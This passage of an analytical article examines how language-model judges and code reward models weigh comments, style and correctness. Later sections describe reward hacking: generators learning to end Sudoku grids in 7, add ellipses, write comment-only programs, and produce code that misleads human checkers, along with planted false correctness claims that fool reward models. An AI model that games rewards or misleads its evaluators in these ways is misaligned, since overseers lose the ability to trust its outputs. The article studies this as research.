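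TRACE cannot show whether judges mistake simple code for fast code, because its chat rubric combines "Efficiency and Simplicity" in one item. That item's example compares `sum(xs)` with a loop that adds up the same list, and both take O(n) time.

### An explicit base case in `stockSpan`

Mittal and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a method called `stockSpan`. For each day in a list of daily prices, it should count the consecutive days immediately before it with prices no higher than that day's. The usual version of this problem also counts the day itself, so the first answer is always 1.

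A common fast solution goes through the prices once and keeps earlier days on a stack, a list from which the program removes the newest item first. The two completions set this up differently. The first begins with an empty stack and lets the loop treat day 0 like every other day:

```java
stack = new Stack<>();
for (int i = 0; i < stocks.length; i++) {
```

The second handles day 0 separately and starts the loop at day 1:

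```java
stack = new Stack<>({0});
out[0] = 1;
for (int i = 1; i < stocks.length; i++) {
```

The developer chose the second completion. GPT-5.1 rated it clearer, because it states the base case explicitly, but rated the first higher on functional alignment. Eight judges each kept the same choice when the order of the completions was swapped, and five of them preferred the first.

GPT-5.1 justified its functional rating by objecting that the separate base case strays from "the minimal functional pattern". That is a complaint about how the code is written, and GPT-5.1 identified no input on which the answer would be wrong. In this example at least, the "functional alignment" rating partly reflects a preference for compact code. Nobody ran the completions, so the higher weight on this item shows only that judges tended to agree with another language model about which code looked right, not that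 they favoured code that works.

The judges who preferred the first completion may still have been right. Mittal and colleagues print only the opening lines, so we can't tell whether either method works, but two details count against the developer's choice. If the price list is empty and `out` has the same length, `out[0] = 1` causes an error, while a loop starting at 0 simply does nothing. And Java, which the code resembles, doesn't accept `new Stack<>({0})`. (The researchers may have shortened the code, in which case the original could have been valid.)

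A five-to-three split is also close to even. Eight tosses of a fair coin give at least five heads 36% of the time. The example helps show what the rubric items mean in practice, but it is weak evidence of a general preference.

An additive regression can hide other differences too. For example, a developer might care about names only when both completions work. The regression has a single coefficient for clarity, so it averages over pairs where names decide the choice and pairs where they make no difference. A judge that followed the same rule but was worse at spotting which completions work could get a different coefficient.

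### How well the judges predicted developers' choices

The judges' overall agreement with developers was low. Here are the accuracies, with plain accuracy first, followed by accuracy on the pairs for which the judge made the same choice in both orders:

| Judge | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6% / 68.1% | 38.8% / 54.0% | 52.4% / 64.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.4% / 62.2% | 41.6% / 53.8% | 57.6% / 65.6% |
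| Skywork Critic | 48.6% / 63.3% | 32.0% / 56.1% | 51.6% / 61.9% |
| Atla Selene 1 | 46.0% / 62.0% | 30.4% / 54.4% | 24.4% / 67.4% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 60.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |
| PairRM (reward model) | 50.6% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The reward models have one figure each because the order of the answers doesn't affect their choices.

Mittal and colleagues' claim that the best judges are only 6 to 18 points above chance refers to the order-consistent figures. The plain figures are often far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because a judge gets no credit for a pair if its choice changes when the order changes. Claude Sonnet 4's results on completion pairs fit this explanation, since 55.6% of 500 pairs is 278, which is 68.1% of 408. It therefore seems to have chosen consistently on 408 pairs and lost all credit for the other 92.

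Counting each inconsistent pair as half right gives a fairer comparison with guessing. By that measure, the best judge scores about 65% on completions, 54% on edits and 64% on chat. Atla Selene 1's high order-consistent score in chat is also less impressive because, by the same arithmetic, it was consistent on only 181 of 500 pairs. For edits, even the best result, Skywork Critic's 56.1%, could be luck, because it is the highest of 13 scores and appears to be based on 285 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3 points.

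Other people don't predict a developer's choice perfectly either. On 30 examples per setting, the majority choice of human annotators matched the original developer's 83% of the time for completions, 67% for edits and 70% for chat. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for edits runs from about 47% to 83%. *BigCodeArena* (2025) reports a larger check on a different set of coding conversations. Two experts ran the code from 470 conversations before choosing, and they agreed with the original users 80% and 86% of the time.

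A judge that predicted developers' preferences perfectly might not be good at recognising correct code. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 models and found that functional correctness and instruction following together predicted human preference better than either did alone. Developers evidently choose code partly for reasons that have little to do with passing tests.

### Do people judge code by its appearance too?

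If developers overrate readable code, a judge that gives readability less weight might be better at finding working code. Experiments offer some evidence that the appearance of code affects people's judgment, though the effects vary with the feature and the question asked.

In 2010, Albayrak and Davenport, in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, asked 88 first-year students to inspect a Java program of about 100 lines with six bugs. Each student saw one of four versions, which differed only in their names and indentation:

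| Version | Bugs found, of 6 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.22 | 5.61 |
| 10 naming faults | 2.32 | 4.73 |
| 10 indentation faults | 1.79 | 4.74 |
| 6 naming and 4 indentation faults | 1.63 | 6.96 |

Students with badly indented code found 0.56 fewer bugs on average, a drop of 25%. Bad names alone made no significant difference. The students also had to report the naming and indentation faults, which took time away from looking for bugs. But ten naming faults presumably took about as long to report as ten indentation faults, so the bad layout itself probably made the bugs harder to see.

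Students raised more false alarms on the clean version than on either version with a single kind of fault, so the false alarms don't suggest that they simply distrusted ugly code. Assignment to the four versions wasn't fully random, and beginners may not behave like professionals. Still, the missed bugs parallel Moon and colleagues' finding that random variable names often made LLM judges accept more incorrect programs.

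Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, directly tested the effect of comments. An assertion is a line that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each saw ten short functions with an assertion written by a language model. They judged whether each assertion correctly described the function's results. Some assertions had explanatory comments, which varied in accuracy.

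The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a leniency of 0.33. On Moon and colleagues' unedited Python programs, GPT-4o had a higher d′, 1.36, but almost the same leniency, 0.34. The tasks are too different for this to show that GPT-4o is the better judge, but programmers clearly tend to accept faulty code too.

One function in the experiment returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the faulty assertion checks for [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion rejected it.

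Comments gave no overall benefit, even when they were exact. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions seemed to reduce accuracy, with the odds of a right answer 0.58 times those with an exact comment. They also raised the programmers' confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. The evidence for the effect on accuracy is only moderately strong (p = 0.037, without a correction for testing several kinds of comment). False descriptions had a similar effect in Moon and colleagues' experiment, where they made GPT-4o worse at telling correct from incorrect programs. But none of the comments shown to the programmers praised the code, so their experiment can't show whether people would be misled by a label such as "correct code".

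Studies of trust come closer to that question, although trusting code isn't the same as judging it correct. In *Application of the heuristic-systematic model to computer code trustworthiness* (2017), 53 professional programmers rated the trustworthiness of 18 Java classes (self-contained units of code) from 1 to 7. The researchers had removed all comments, made the layout of some classes worse, and labelled the source of each as "reputable" or "unknown". The most readable classes received an average rating of 4.85, and the least readable 4.11. In a repeat with 73 programmers recruited online, the averages were closer, at 4.98 and 4.76. Both times, classes labelled "reputable" were rated about half a point higher than those labelled "unknown".

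Better-organised code, however, received lower trust ratings in both samples. This odd result might have arisen because each of the 18 combinations of label, layout and organisation seems to have appeared in only one of the 18 classes. If so, some of the differences in ratings may come from the classes themselves rather than the changes made to them, and repeating the study with the same classes wouldn't reveal the problem.

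The evidence on whether comments affect people's willingness to use code is mixed. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions with or without comments and measured how closely the programmers' submissions resembled those solutions. Comments significantly affected how much of the code programmers adopted, whatever their level of expertise. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (2020), 51 programmers rated repairs to C programs. Comments at the top of the file had no significant effect on their trust, but they trusted a repair more when they believed a person had written it.

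## What do reward models learn from code preferences?

A reward model learns to reward comments when its training labels favour commented code more often than correctness alone would explain. Whether it then ranks faulty code with comments above working code without them depends mainly on how the labels rank such pairs. Reward models trained on test results, or on a large 2026 dataset of code preferences, are much less affected by planted claims of correctness than general-purpose reward models are. But none of the studies isolates the effect of ordinary comments or library imports on a reward model trained on code preferences.

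### How comments get a weight

Suppose that a reward model notices only two things about a program, whether it is correct and whether it has comments. Its score is

r = a·(correct) + b·(commented)

where each bracket is 1 if the program has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Training has to find the weights a and b. All the win rates in this example are invented.

When both programs in a pair are correct, labellers choose the commented one 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of P corresponds to a score difference of ln(P/(1 − P)), so comments add b = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to a program's score. When a correct program without comments is paired with an incorrect one with them, labellers choose the correct one 70% of the time. If correctness adds a to the score, then a − b = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so a = 2.23. This model therefore rewards comments, but it rewards correctness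 more.

Suppose instead that the labellers can't check whether the code works, and choose the correct program in only 40% of these conflicts. Then a − b = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and a falls to 0.98. The incorrect program with comments now scores 1.39, higher than the correct program without them, which scores 0.98. The 80% figure for pairs where both programs are correct is the same in both cases, so looking only at those pairs would not reveal the difference.

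The decisive data are the pairs in which style and correctness favour different programs. A dataset has no such pairs if the correct program always has comments and the incorrect one never does. If labellers then choose the correct program 95% of the time, the data determine only the sum of the weights on correctness (a) and comments (b), which is ln 19 ≈ 2.94. A model with a = 2.94 and b = 0 fits perfectly, and so does one with a = 0 and b = 2.94, which ignores correctness. Pairs that differ in only one property would determine both weights, but those weights would predict labellers' choices when the properties conflict only if the two effects are additive.

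A reward model can learn to favor comments even from perfect labels. Suppose the labels come from reliable tests, but for some pairs the model can't otherwise predict from the text which program works. If the commented program is correct in 60% of those pairs, training will give comments a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This weight reflects the fair evidence described earlier, but it stays the same after training even if comments stop being a sign of good code.

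### CodeFavor and the reliability of labels

Liu and colleagues presented CodeFavor in 2024 as the first openly published method for training models to choose between two programs. Their three developers scored 84.9% on correctness and 74.9% on speed, with a tie counted as half right. They called a tie on about 19% of pairs for correctness and about 11% for speed. From these rates, we calculate that when they did choose, they were right 93% of the time on correctness and 78% on speed.

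The developers' confidence ratings wouldn't have helped identify the wrong labels. No developer reported low confidence in any category, and for speed, 88.7% of the confidence ratings were "high" and 11.3% were "very high".

A reward model trained on labels that are 78% accurate may or may not learn to favour comments, depending on which pairs are mislabelled. Suppose the earlier two-feature model has speed in place of correctness, and the faster program has the comments in half of the pairs and the slower program has them in the other half. If labellers are right 78% of the time in both halves, a + b and a − b both equal 1.27, so b, the weight on comments, is 0. The mistakes only reduce a, the weight on speed. If labellers are right 96% of the time when the faster program has the comments and 60% when the slower one does, the average is still 78%, but a is 1.79 and b is 1.39. The developers'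 scores can't show which case is closer to the truth, because Liu and colleagues removed all comments from the speed and correctness pairs.

Training used about 62,000 pairs generated with Llama 3 models instead of the developers' labels. For a third of the pairs, the 70B model read a real change to a public codebase, discarded it if it was trivial, and rewrote the old and new versions as a pair with the new one preferred. For the rest, the 8B model wrote a program and the 70B model criticised and revised it, with the revision preferred. Neither method runs the code, so the labels reflect a larger model's judgment of what is an improvement.

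In the draft-and-revision pairs, the preferred program always comes from the 70B model and the rejected one from the 8B model, so a model trained on them could do well by recognising the 70B model's style. Liu and colleagues removed the comments from these pairs because model-written comments might let faulty code "sound right", but they couldn't remove every trace of authorship. In one of their control experiments, the 70B model wrote both the draft and the revision. A 12B model trained on those pairs picked the correct program 60.7% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the original method, so recognising the 70B model's style doesn't seem to explain the original result.

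Leaving comments in the training data had mixed effects on judgments of correctness:

| Comments in training | Comments in the test | 12B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 63.0% | 59.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 52.1% | 60.5% |
| Yes | No | 55.8% | 63.2% |

The 12B model did little better than guessing after training with comments, while the 7B model did about as well as before. Both models trained with comments picked the correct program slightly more often when the test code had no comments, but they picked the faster program less often. They may have learned to use comments as a useful sign of speed, which didn't help them find bugs. We can't calculate b from these results because both programs in each pair had comments. CodeFavor's models also compare two programs directly instead of scoring each one, so they aren't reward models in the strict sense.

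Liu and colleagues estimate that the three developers cost $6.10 per pair at California's minimum wage. At that rate, labelling 350,000 pairs would cost about $2.1 million.

### 350,000 preferences in Themis

Paul and colleagues collected a dataset of that size in 2026 without paying people to compare programs. It covers five criteria (correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security) and eight programming languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby). They used it to train Themis-RM, a family of reward models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

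Many of the pairs come from commits, which are recorded changes to a codebase. The new version is the preferred program, and the purpose of the change determines the criterion. To identify that purpose, Paul and colleagues trained classifiers to pick out likely commits, then used several language models to reject any with a mixed or unclear aim. Other pairs come from programming contests, with labels for correctness, running time or memory use. The rest use model-written answers into which the researchers introduced errors.

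Commits are a better source of labels than an overall impression of two programs. A commit that only fixes a bug should leave the names and most of the comments alone, so the two versions differ mainly in correctness. A commit that only tidies the code should leave its behaviour alone. Both kinds correspond to the pairs in the two-feature example that differ in one property. However, commits rarely pair a correct but ugly program with a neat but faulty one. A bug fix may also come with a new comment explaining it, which would again link comments to correct code.

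Paul and colleagues tested their models and dozens of existing ones on about 8,900 further pairs. These are some of the results, as the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the better program the higher score:

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
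| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

Athene and Skywork are general-purpose reward models, while CodeScaler and AceCodeRM learned from the results of running code. All four scored lowest on speed, where Athene's 67.1% was the highest of any existing model in the comparison. Paul and colleagues conclude that current reward models are largely unusable for criteria such as efficiency and security, often scoring no better than chance. That conclusion is fair for the weaker models but too harsh for Athene, which was right on more than three-quarters of the security pairs.

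The benchmark doesn't record which program in a speed pair is more readable, so a low score for speed doesn't show that a model preferred readable code to fast code.

Part of Themis-RM's lead probably comes from training on data similar to the benchmark. Some of the contest collections that supply the benchmark also supplied training pairs. Paul and colleagues also selected the training and benchmark commits with nearly the same procedure, although the benchmark's commits come from different codebases and later dates.

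The benchmark's speed labels are stronger than its readability labels. Of its 1,309 speed pairs, 1,071 come from collections with performance measurements. For readability, 1,371 of the 1,499 pairs are commits that language models classified as style improvements. A developer made each change and the project accepted it, but nobody was asked which version was easier to read. A high readability score therefore means a reward model can recognise the kind of tidying developers do.

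Most existing reward models did worse on bug fixes from commits than on contest code. They also struggled to tell a fully correct program from one that passed most of its tests, although this evidence comes from only 37 pairs.

### Do separate scores for each criterion solve the problem?

Themis-RM's prompt names the criterion, so each criterion can in principle have its own weights. If readability labels favour the commented program in 80% of otherwise equal pairs, b should be 1.39 for the readability score but still 0 for the correctness score.

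The comment bonus will be 0 only if the correctness labels reflect correctness alone. Suppose that labellers are asked only about correctness, but when both programs are correct they choose the commented one 60% of the time. The correctness score then contains a comment bonus of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A developer who doesn't care about readability can leave out the readability score, but that won't remove the bonus from the correctness score. Labels from language models carry the same risk. If the models that sort commits tend to mistake tidier code for faster code, the speed score will partly reward tidiness.

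To see how much the criteria overlap, Paul and colleagues trained 8B models on the preferences for one criterion at a time:

| Training preferences | Correctness | Speed | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| Speed only | 74.9 | 82.7 | 60.2 |
| Readability only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| All five | 91.8 | 83.7 | 86.1 |

A model trained to recognise correct code learned little about speed. Surprisingly, the model trained on readability was better at picking the correct program than at picking the more readable one. This doesn't show that it would reject neat but faulty code, because the two programs in a correctness pair are often similar in style.

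Paul and colleagues attribute some of this overlap to the functional changes that often accompany improvements in other qualities. If so, some pairs labelled for readability or speed also differ in what the code does, despite the effort to exclude commits with more than one purpose. A less welcome possibility is that a model learns general signs of revised code, which would help with all five criteria because the preferred program in every commit pair is the later version. The published results can't separate these explanations.

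Naming the criterion in the prompt raised the 8B model's average over the whole benchmark by only 1.9 points, from 87.9% for a version trained without criteria to 89.8% for the standard version. The gain was largest for readability, at 4 points, and only about 1 point for correctness. A single all-purpose score should have done much worse if the benchmark contained many pairs in which the faster program was harder to read. The small gain suggests that such conflicts are rare in the benchmark, which would make it a weak test of how Themis-RM handles them.

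### Tests that change the style and keep the correctness

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests reward models on correct and incorrect answers in several styles, with code as one of its four subjects. One language model wrote both answers, and people checked which was correct. Researchers can therefore compare a plain correct answer with a more polished wrong one. But an answer's style includes more than the comments in its code, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of comments.

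Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, edited the code directly. They took pairs of Python programs and added "# bad" to the end of every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one. In a milder version, they added "# bad" to both. They also ran both programs through a minifier, which shortens names and removes unnecessary spaces. This makes both programs equally hard to read, and a reward model that judged only correctness would keep the same ranking. All ten reward models tested lost accuracy on the benchmark's edited questions and answers, and many of the harsher edits took accuracy below chance. But that finding covers 28 kinds of edit to text, mathematics and code, so it doesn't measure the effect of comments on code.

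In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) ran the cleanest test of ordinary-looking comments. For each of 353 short Python problems, they took a correct solution and made a faulty copy by changing one element, such as raising a number to the fourth power instead of the third. They added comments and docstrings (descriptions inside a function) to a copy of each, and ran all four versions to check that the comments hadn't changed the test results.

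The reward model was a small one from 2023 that had learned general preferences rather than preferences between programs. On average, comments raised its score by 0.083 for correct code and by 0.154 for faulty code. Correctness raised the score by 0.158 when neither program had comments, so adding comments to faulty code raised its score almost as much as correctness did. The model chose the correct program over the faulty one 50.7% of the time when only the faulty one had comments, and 61.5% of the time when only the correct one had them.

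The coin-flip result reflects the model's poor ability to identify correct code as much as its preference for comments. Averaging the two figures gives 56%, so the model barely beat chance at picking the correct program even with the advantage of comments balanced out. The bonus of 0.154 is also small. In the Bradley-Terry model, it raises the commented program's chance of winning from 50% to 54% when the two programs are otherwise equal, and it would have little effect in a reward model that gave correctness a weight of 2.

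The two weights weren't additive, either. The advantage of correct code fell from 0.158 to 0.087 when both programs had comments, so the comments also made it harder for the model to tell the programs apart. A prediction based only on pairs that differ in one property would not have accounted for this.

The model also didn't consistently score commented code higher. A single comment line without a docstring lowered its score by 0.20 to 0.23, while comments and docstrings raised it by 1.24 on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. A larger model from the same family scored the commented versions lower. Weon and Kang also ran the code test on three newer judges and found that formatting explained none of the variation in the judges' scores, though they warn that three judges are too few to show how common this is. The weight on comments evidently has to be measured for each reward model,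 and this model's figures can't be applied to models trained on code preferences.

### Planted claims in reward models trained on code

Paul and colleagues tested reward models trained on code preferences against misleading comments, using edited programs from *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026). Three of the edits make the incorrect program look better, by stating that it is correct, crediting an experienced developer, or presenting it as the official solution. The other three make the correct program look worse, by stating that it is incorrect, blaming a junior developer, or claiming an error that isn't there.

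These edits were the most misleading of twelve candidates in a trial with prompted models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each edit, Venkatkrishna and colleagues looked at the cases in which a model changed its answer and calculated the share that switched to the incorrect program. If the changes were random, the share would be about 50%. It was 71% for false error comments, but only 56% for scrambled names and 51% for minified code. The final set therefore excluded changes to names and layout.

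These are the Python results for the edited pairs, next to each model's score on the correctness pairs of the Themis benchmark:

| Reward model | Benchmark correctness pairs | Pairs with planted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 55.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 87.3% | 57.7% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 75.4% |
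| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 74.5% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 83.0% |

The general-purpose models did only slightly better than chance on the edited pairs. CodeScaler-8B and the 8B Skywork model are the same size and almost equally accurate on the benchmark, but CodeScaler was 18 points better when the comments were misleading. AceCodeRM-32B was much less accurate than the general-purpose models on the benchmark but still beat them on the edited pairs. The two-feature example predicts this if labels from test results give correctness more weight relative to claims in the comments. Themis-RM-8B also learned to reward readability, but it did about as well as CodeScaler, which suggests that the readability preferences didn't make it much more vulnerable to misleading comments.

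The two columns come from different programs, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the claims lowered accuracy. Paul and colleagues don't report how the reward models did on the same pairs before editing. They also pool the six edits, so we can't tell whether a false description lowered accuracy more than a boast about the author. None of the edits adds a truthful comment or an unnecessary import.

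Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared accuracy on unedited and edited programs, but for a different kind of judge. They trained language models to reason about a list of two to five programs and pick the one that passes every test, rewarding only correct choices. The training programs had no planted claims. With the longest reasoning allowed in training, the 14B judge's accuracy was 88.0% on unedited programs and 83.7% on edited ones. The 7B judge fell from 74.8% to 65.0%, and the 1.5B judge from 49.6% to 41.0%, where guessing would have scored 32.1%.

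All of these lists were fairly easy, because the incorrect programs passed less than half of their tests. When the incorrect programs passed at least 70%, the 14B judge's accuracy was only 66.8%, even without planted claims. Venkatkrishna and colleagues didn't add misleading comments to those programs, although Moon and colleagues' results suggest that a comment is most likely to change the choice in close cases.

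## What happens when a code generator is trained on such a judge?

Training a code generator on a judge that favours comments should make it comment more, but its programs won't necessarily get worse. If the judge also rewards correct code and the generator can already write some, comments and correct code should both become more common. Correctness is at risk mainly when correct answers are rare, when comments and correctness conflict, or when the judge gives correctness little weight. These predictions follow from the mathematics of training. Experiments so far support them only indirectly, because they used rewards with other flaws.

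### How a bonus changes what the generator writes

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes programs, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained their generators in this way, maximising the average of

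r(y) − β · log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, p(y) is its new probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible p, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the average. That requires the expression above to have the same value for every answer, which gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

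A bonus of b therefore multiplies the odds of the feature that earns it by exp(b/β). With the comment bonus of 1.39 from the earlier two-feature example and β = 0.5, the odds of commenting rise 16-fold. A generator that put comments in 30% of its programs would then put them in 87%. The share would be 63% with a stronger penalty (β = 1) and 99% with a weaker one (β = 0.25).

The same formula applies to correctness. Suppose the generator includes comments in correct and faulty programs equally often, and the judge adds an amount *a* to the score of a correct program. The table shows the share of correct programs after training with β = 0.5, for three values of *a*. The first two values come from the earlier example, and the third represents a judge whose score barely depends on correctness.

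| Correct before training | a = 2.23 | a = 0.98 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 88% | 60% |
| 10% | 91% | 44% | 14% |
| 1% | 47% | 7% | 1.5% |

The share of programs with comments rises to 87% in every case. Correctness rises too, even with a = 0.98, where the judge ranks a faulty program with comments above a correct one without them. Both can rise together because a correct program with comments earns both rewards. Under these assumptions, removing the comment bonus wouldn't change any figure in the table.

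The bonus could still limit gains in correctness if developers stopped training at a fixed distance from the starting model instead of fixing β. In the top left case, the change in commenting accounts for slightly more than half of that distance, measured as the average of log(p/p₀). Without the bonus, all of the distance could go toward making the generator more correct.

### When a comment bonus does harm

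In the right-hand column, where correctness has little weight, the generator's share of correct programs rises only from 10% to 14%, while its commenting rate nearly triples. Someone looking only at the judge's scores would see a large improvement, but most of it comes from comments.

Rare correct answers are a bigger problem in practice than the formula suggests, because the generator learns from a limited number of attempts. If 1% of its programs for a problem are correct and it writes eight, there is a 92% chance that all eight are wrong. A reward for passing every test would then give them all zero, and the generator would learn nothing from them under common training methods that compare attempts at the same problem. A learned judge would still give the eight programs different scores. If they are all equally wrong, those differences can come only from features such as comments, and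 the generator will learn to produce more of those features.

Giving partial credit for each test passed also produces a signal when every attempt fails, but that signal may not be useful. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward and found that partial credit didn't reliably improve the final generator. Programs that passed more tests weren't consistently closer to a full solution, and partly correct attempts at the same problem could pull the training in opposite directions.

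Comments and correctness can also conflict. For example, if a length limit cuts off long answers, a program with many comments may never reach its last line. Let c₁ be the share of correct programs that have comments before training, and c₀ the share of faulty ones. With the 16-fold comment effect above, the odds of a correct program become

new odds = old odds × exp(a/β) × (1 + 15c₁) / (1 + 15c₀)

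If the two shares are equal, the last factor is 1 and the bonus does no harm. Suppose instead that 40% of programs are correct, none of the correct ones has comments, and half of the faulty ones do. With a = 2.23, training still raises correctness to 87%. With a = 0.98, it lowers correctness to 36%, or to 21% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.25. So training on a judge that ranks commented faulty code above plain correct code lowers correctness when the generator can't easily write code that is both correct and commented.

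### Choosing the best of several programs

Developers can also use a judge without training the generator, by having the judge pick the highest-scoring of several candidates. A bonus for comments then affects the choice only when some candidates have comments and others don't.

Suppose that half of a generator's programs are correct, 30% have comments, and the two properties are independent. Among four candidates, at least one is correct 94% of the time. A judge with a = 2.23 always picks a correct program if there is one, so it picks correctly 94% of the time. A judge with a = 0.98 does so 70% of the time, because a faulty program with comments sometimes scores higher than a correct one without them. If the generator put comments in every program, this judge would also reach 94%.

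Drawing more candidates usually helps, but it can make the choice worse when style and correctness conflict. In the earlier case, where 40% of programs are correct but never have comments, the judge with a = 0.98 picks a correct program 23% of the time from four candidates and 0.3% of the time from sixteen, because a larger set is more likely to include a faulty program with comments.

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) observed a similar decline when ranking programs mainly with code-checking tools rather than a learned judge. On two Gemma models, the selected programs passed the hidden tests less often as the number of candidates grew. A conflict like the one above may not be the cause. On contests held after the models' training data ended, none of the techniques changed correctness by more than chance could explain.

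### How generators have exploited flawed rewards

Pang and colleagues showed how far a generator can exploit a small error in a learned reward. They trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids from a million examples, 500 of which were invalid grids labelled as valid. These 500 grids were the only examples that ended in 7. The classifier was right 99.3% of the time on test data similar to its training data, but it accepted every one of 1,000 other invalid grids that ended in 7.

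They then trained a generator to complete partly filled grids, using the classifier's estimate of validity as the reward. Eventually, about 85% of its grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct completions. The average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A generator trained only on examples, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

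The exponential formula doesn't fully explain this collapse. If the generator started out about as good as the one trained on examples, it could already complete most grids, and a valid grid earned about as much as an invalid one ending in 7. The formula would then favour a final 7 only for the grids that the generator could hardly ever complete, at most about a quarter of them. But the formula describes the best possible result. Real training moves in small steps, and the generator can come to rely on a trick that works for every grid and lose its ability to complete them correctly.

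The same thing happened with naturally occurring errors. Experts checking translations for mistakes marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, and a reward model trained on these labels learned to score ellipses highly. After reinforcement learning, more than three-quarters of the generator's translations contained an ellipsis, despite a penalty for diverging from the starting model. Their score for similarity to human translations never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a translation model trained only on examples. These were small models from 2022 and none of them wrote code, but adding a comment to a program is just as easy as adding an ellipsis to a sentence.

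In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a generator for code in which an automatic checker found no defects. The generator learned to exploit this reward by writing empty programs or only comments, which gave the checker no defects to find. The checker wasn't a learned judge, but the case shows what can happen when a reward gives no weight to correctness.

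They then combined the two goals:

reward = α · (1 if the checker finds no defects, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · (share of tests passed)

They also gave a reward of −1 to any program that didn't run. They report that generators trained on this combination generally did better than the alternatives on tests and quality together. The choice of α still matters, because one of the checkers counts a missing type annotation as a defect, and adding an annotation usually doesn't change what a Python program computes. With α = 0.5, a program that passes every test but lacks an annotation gets 0.5, while a fully annotated program that passes only 60% of the tests gets 0.8.

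Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that a flawed reward can also make code less readable. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded a 7-billion-parameter generator for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs mostly by writing two or three simple tests.

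Ten students then judged programs the generator had written before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the later programs, although correctness had barely improved. On problems where both versions of the generator had failed, the students' approval of the faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the later programs, but with so few students the increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

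The later faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. One passed all the tests a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test. Wen and colleagues suggest that the tangled code made students rely on tests, which the generator had become good at passing. The reward didn't depend on readability, so the code could get harder to follow without lowering it. When the researchers rewarded the generator for passing every test instead, correctness did improve, and the faulty programs misled people much less.

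### Training for speed, brevity and simplicity

Whether training for style reduces correctness depends partly on which programs the training pairs compare. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained six small open models on separate sets of pairs for correctness, speed, brevity, simplicity and other properties. The labels came from tests and measuring tools, not from people or a learned judge. For brevity, they paired the shortest and longest solutions to each problem, and for simplicity, those with the fewest and the most independent paths through the code.

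They compared fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a combination of both. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the preferred program. DPO uses both the preferred and the rejected program, and needs no separate reward model. The exponential formula can be rearranged to r(y) = β · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the generator to fit the preferences.

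These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 500 problems, with five attempts at each:

| Training pairs and measure | Before | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: problems solved | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Speed: correct programs faster than the reference | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% |
| Brevity: correct programs shorter than the reference | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |
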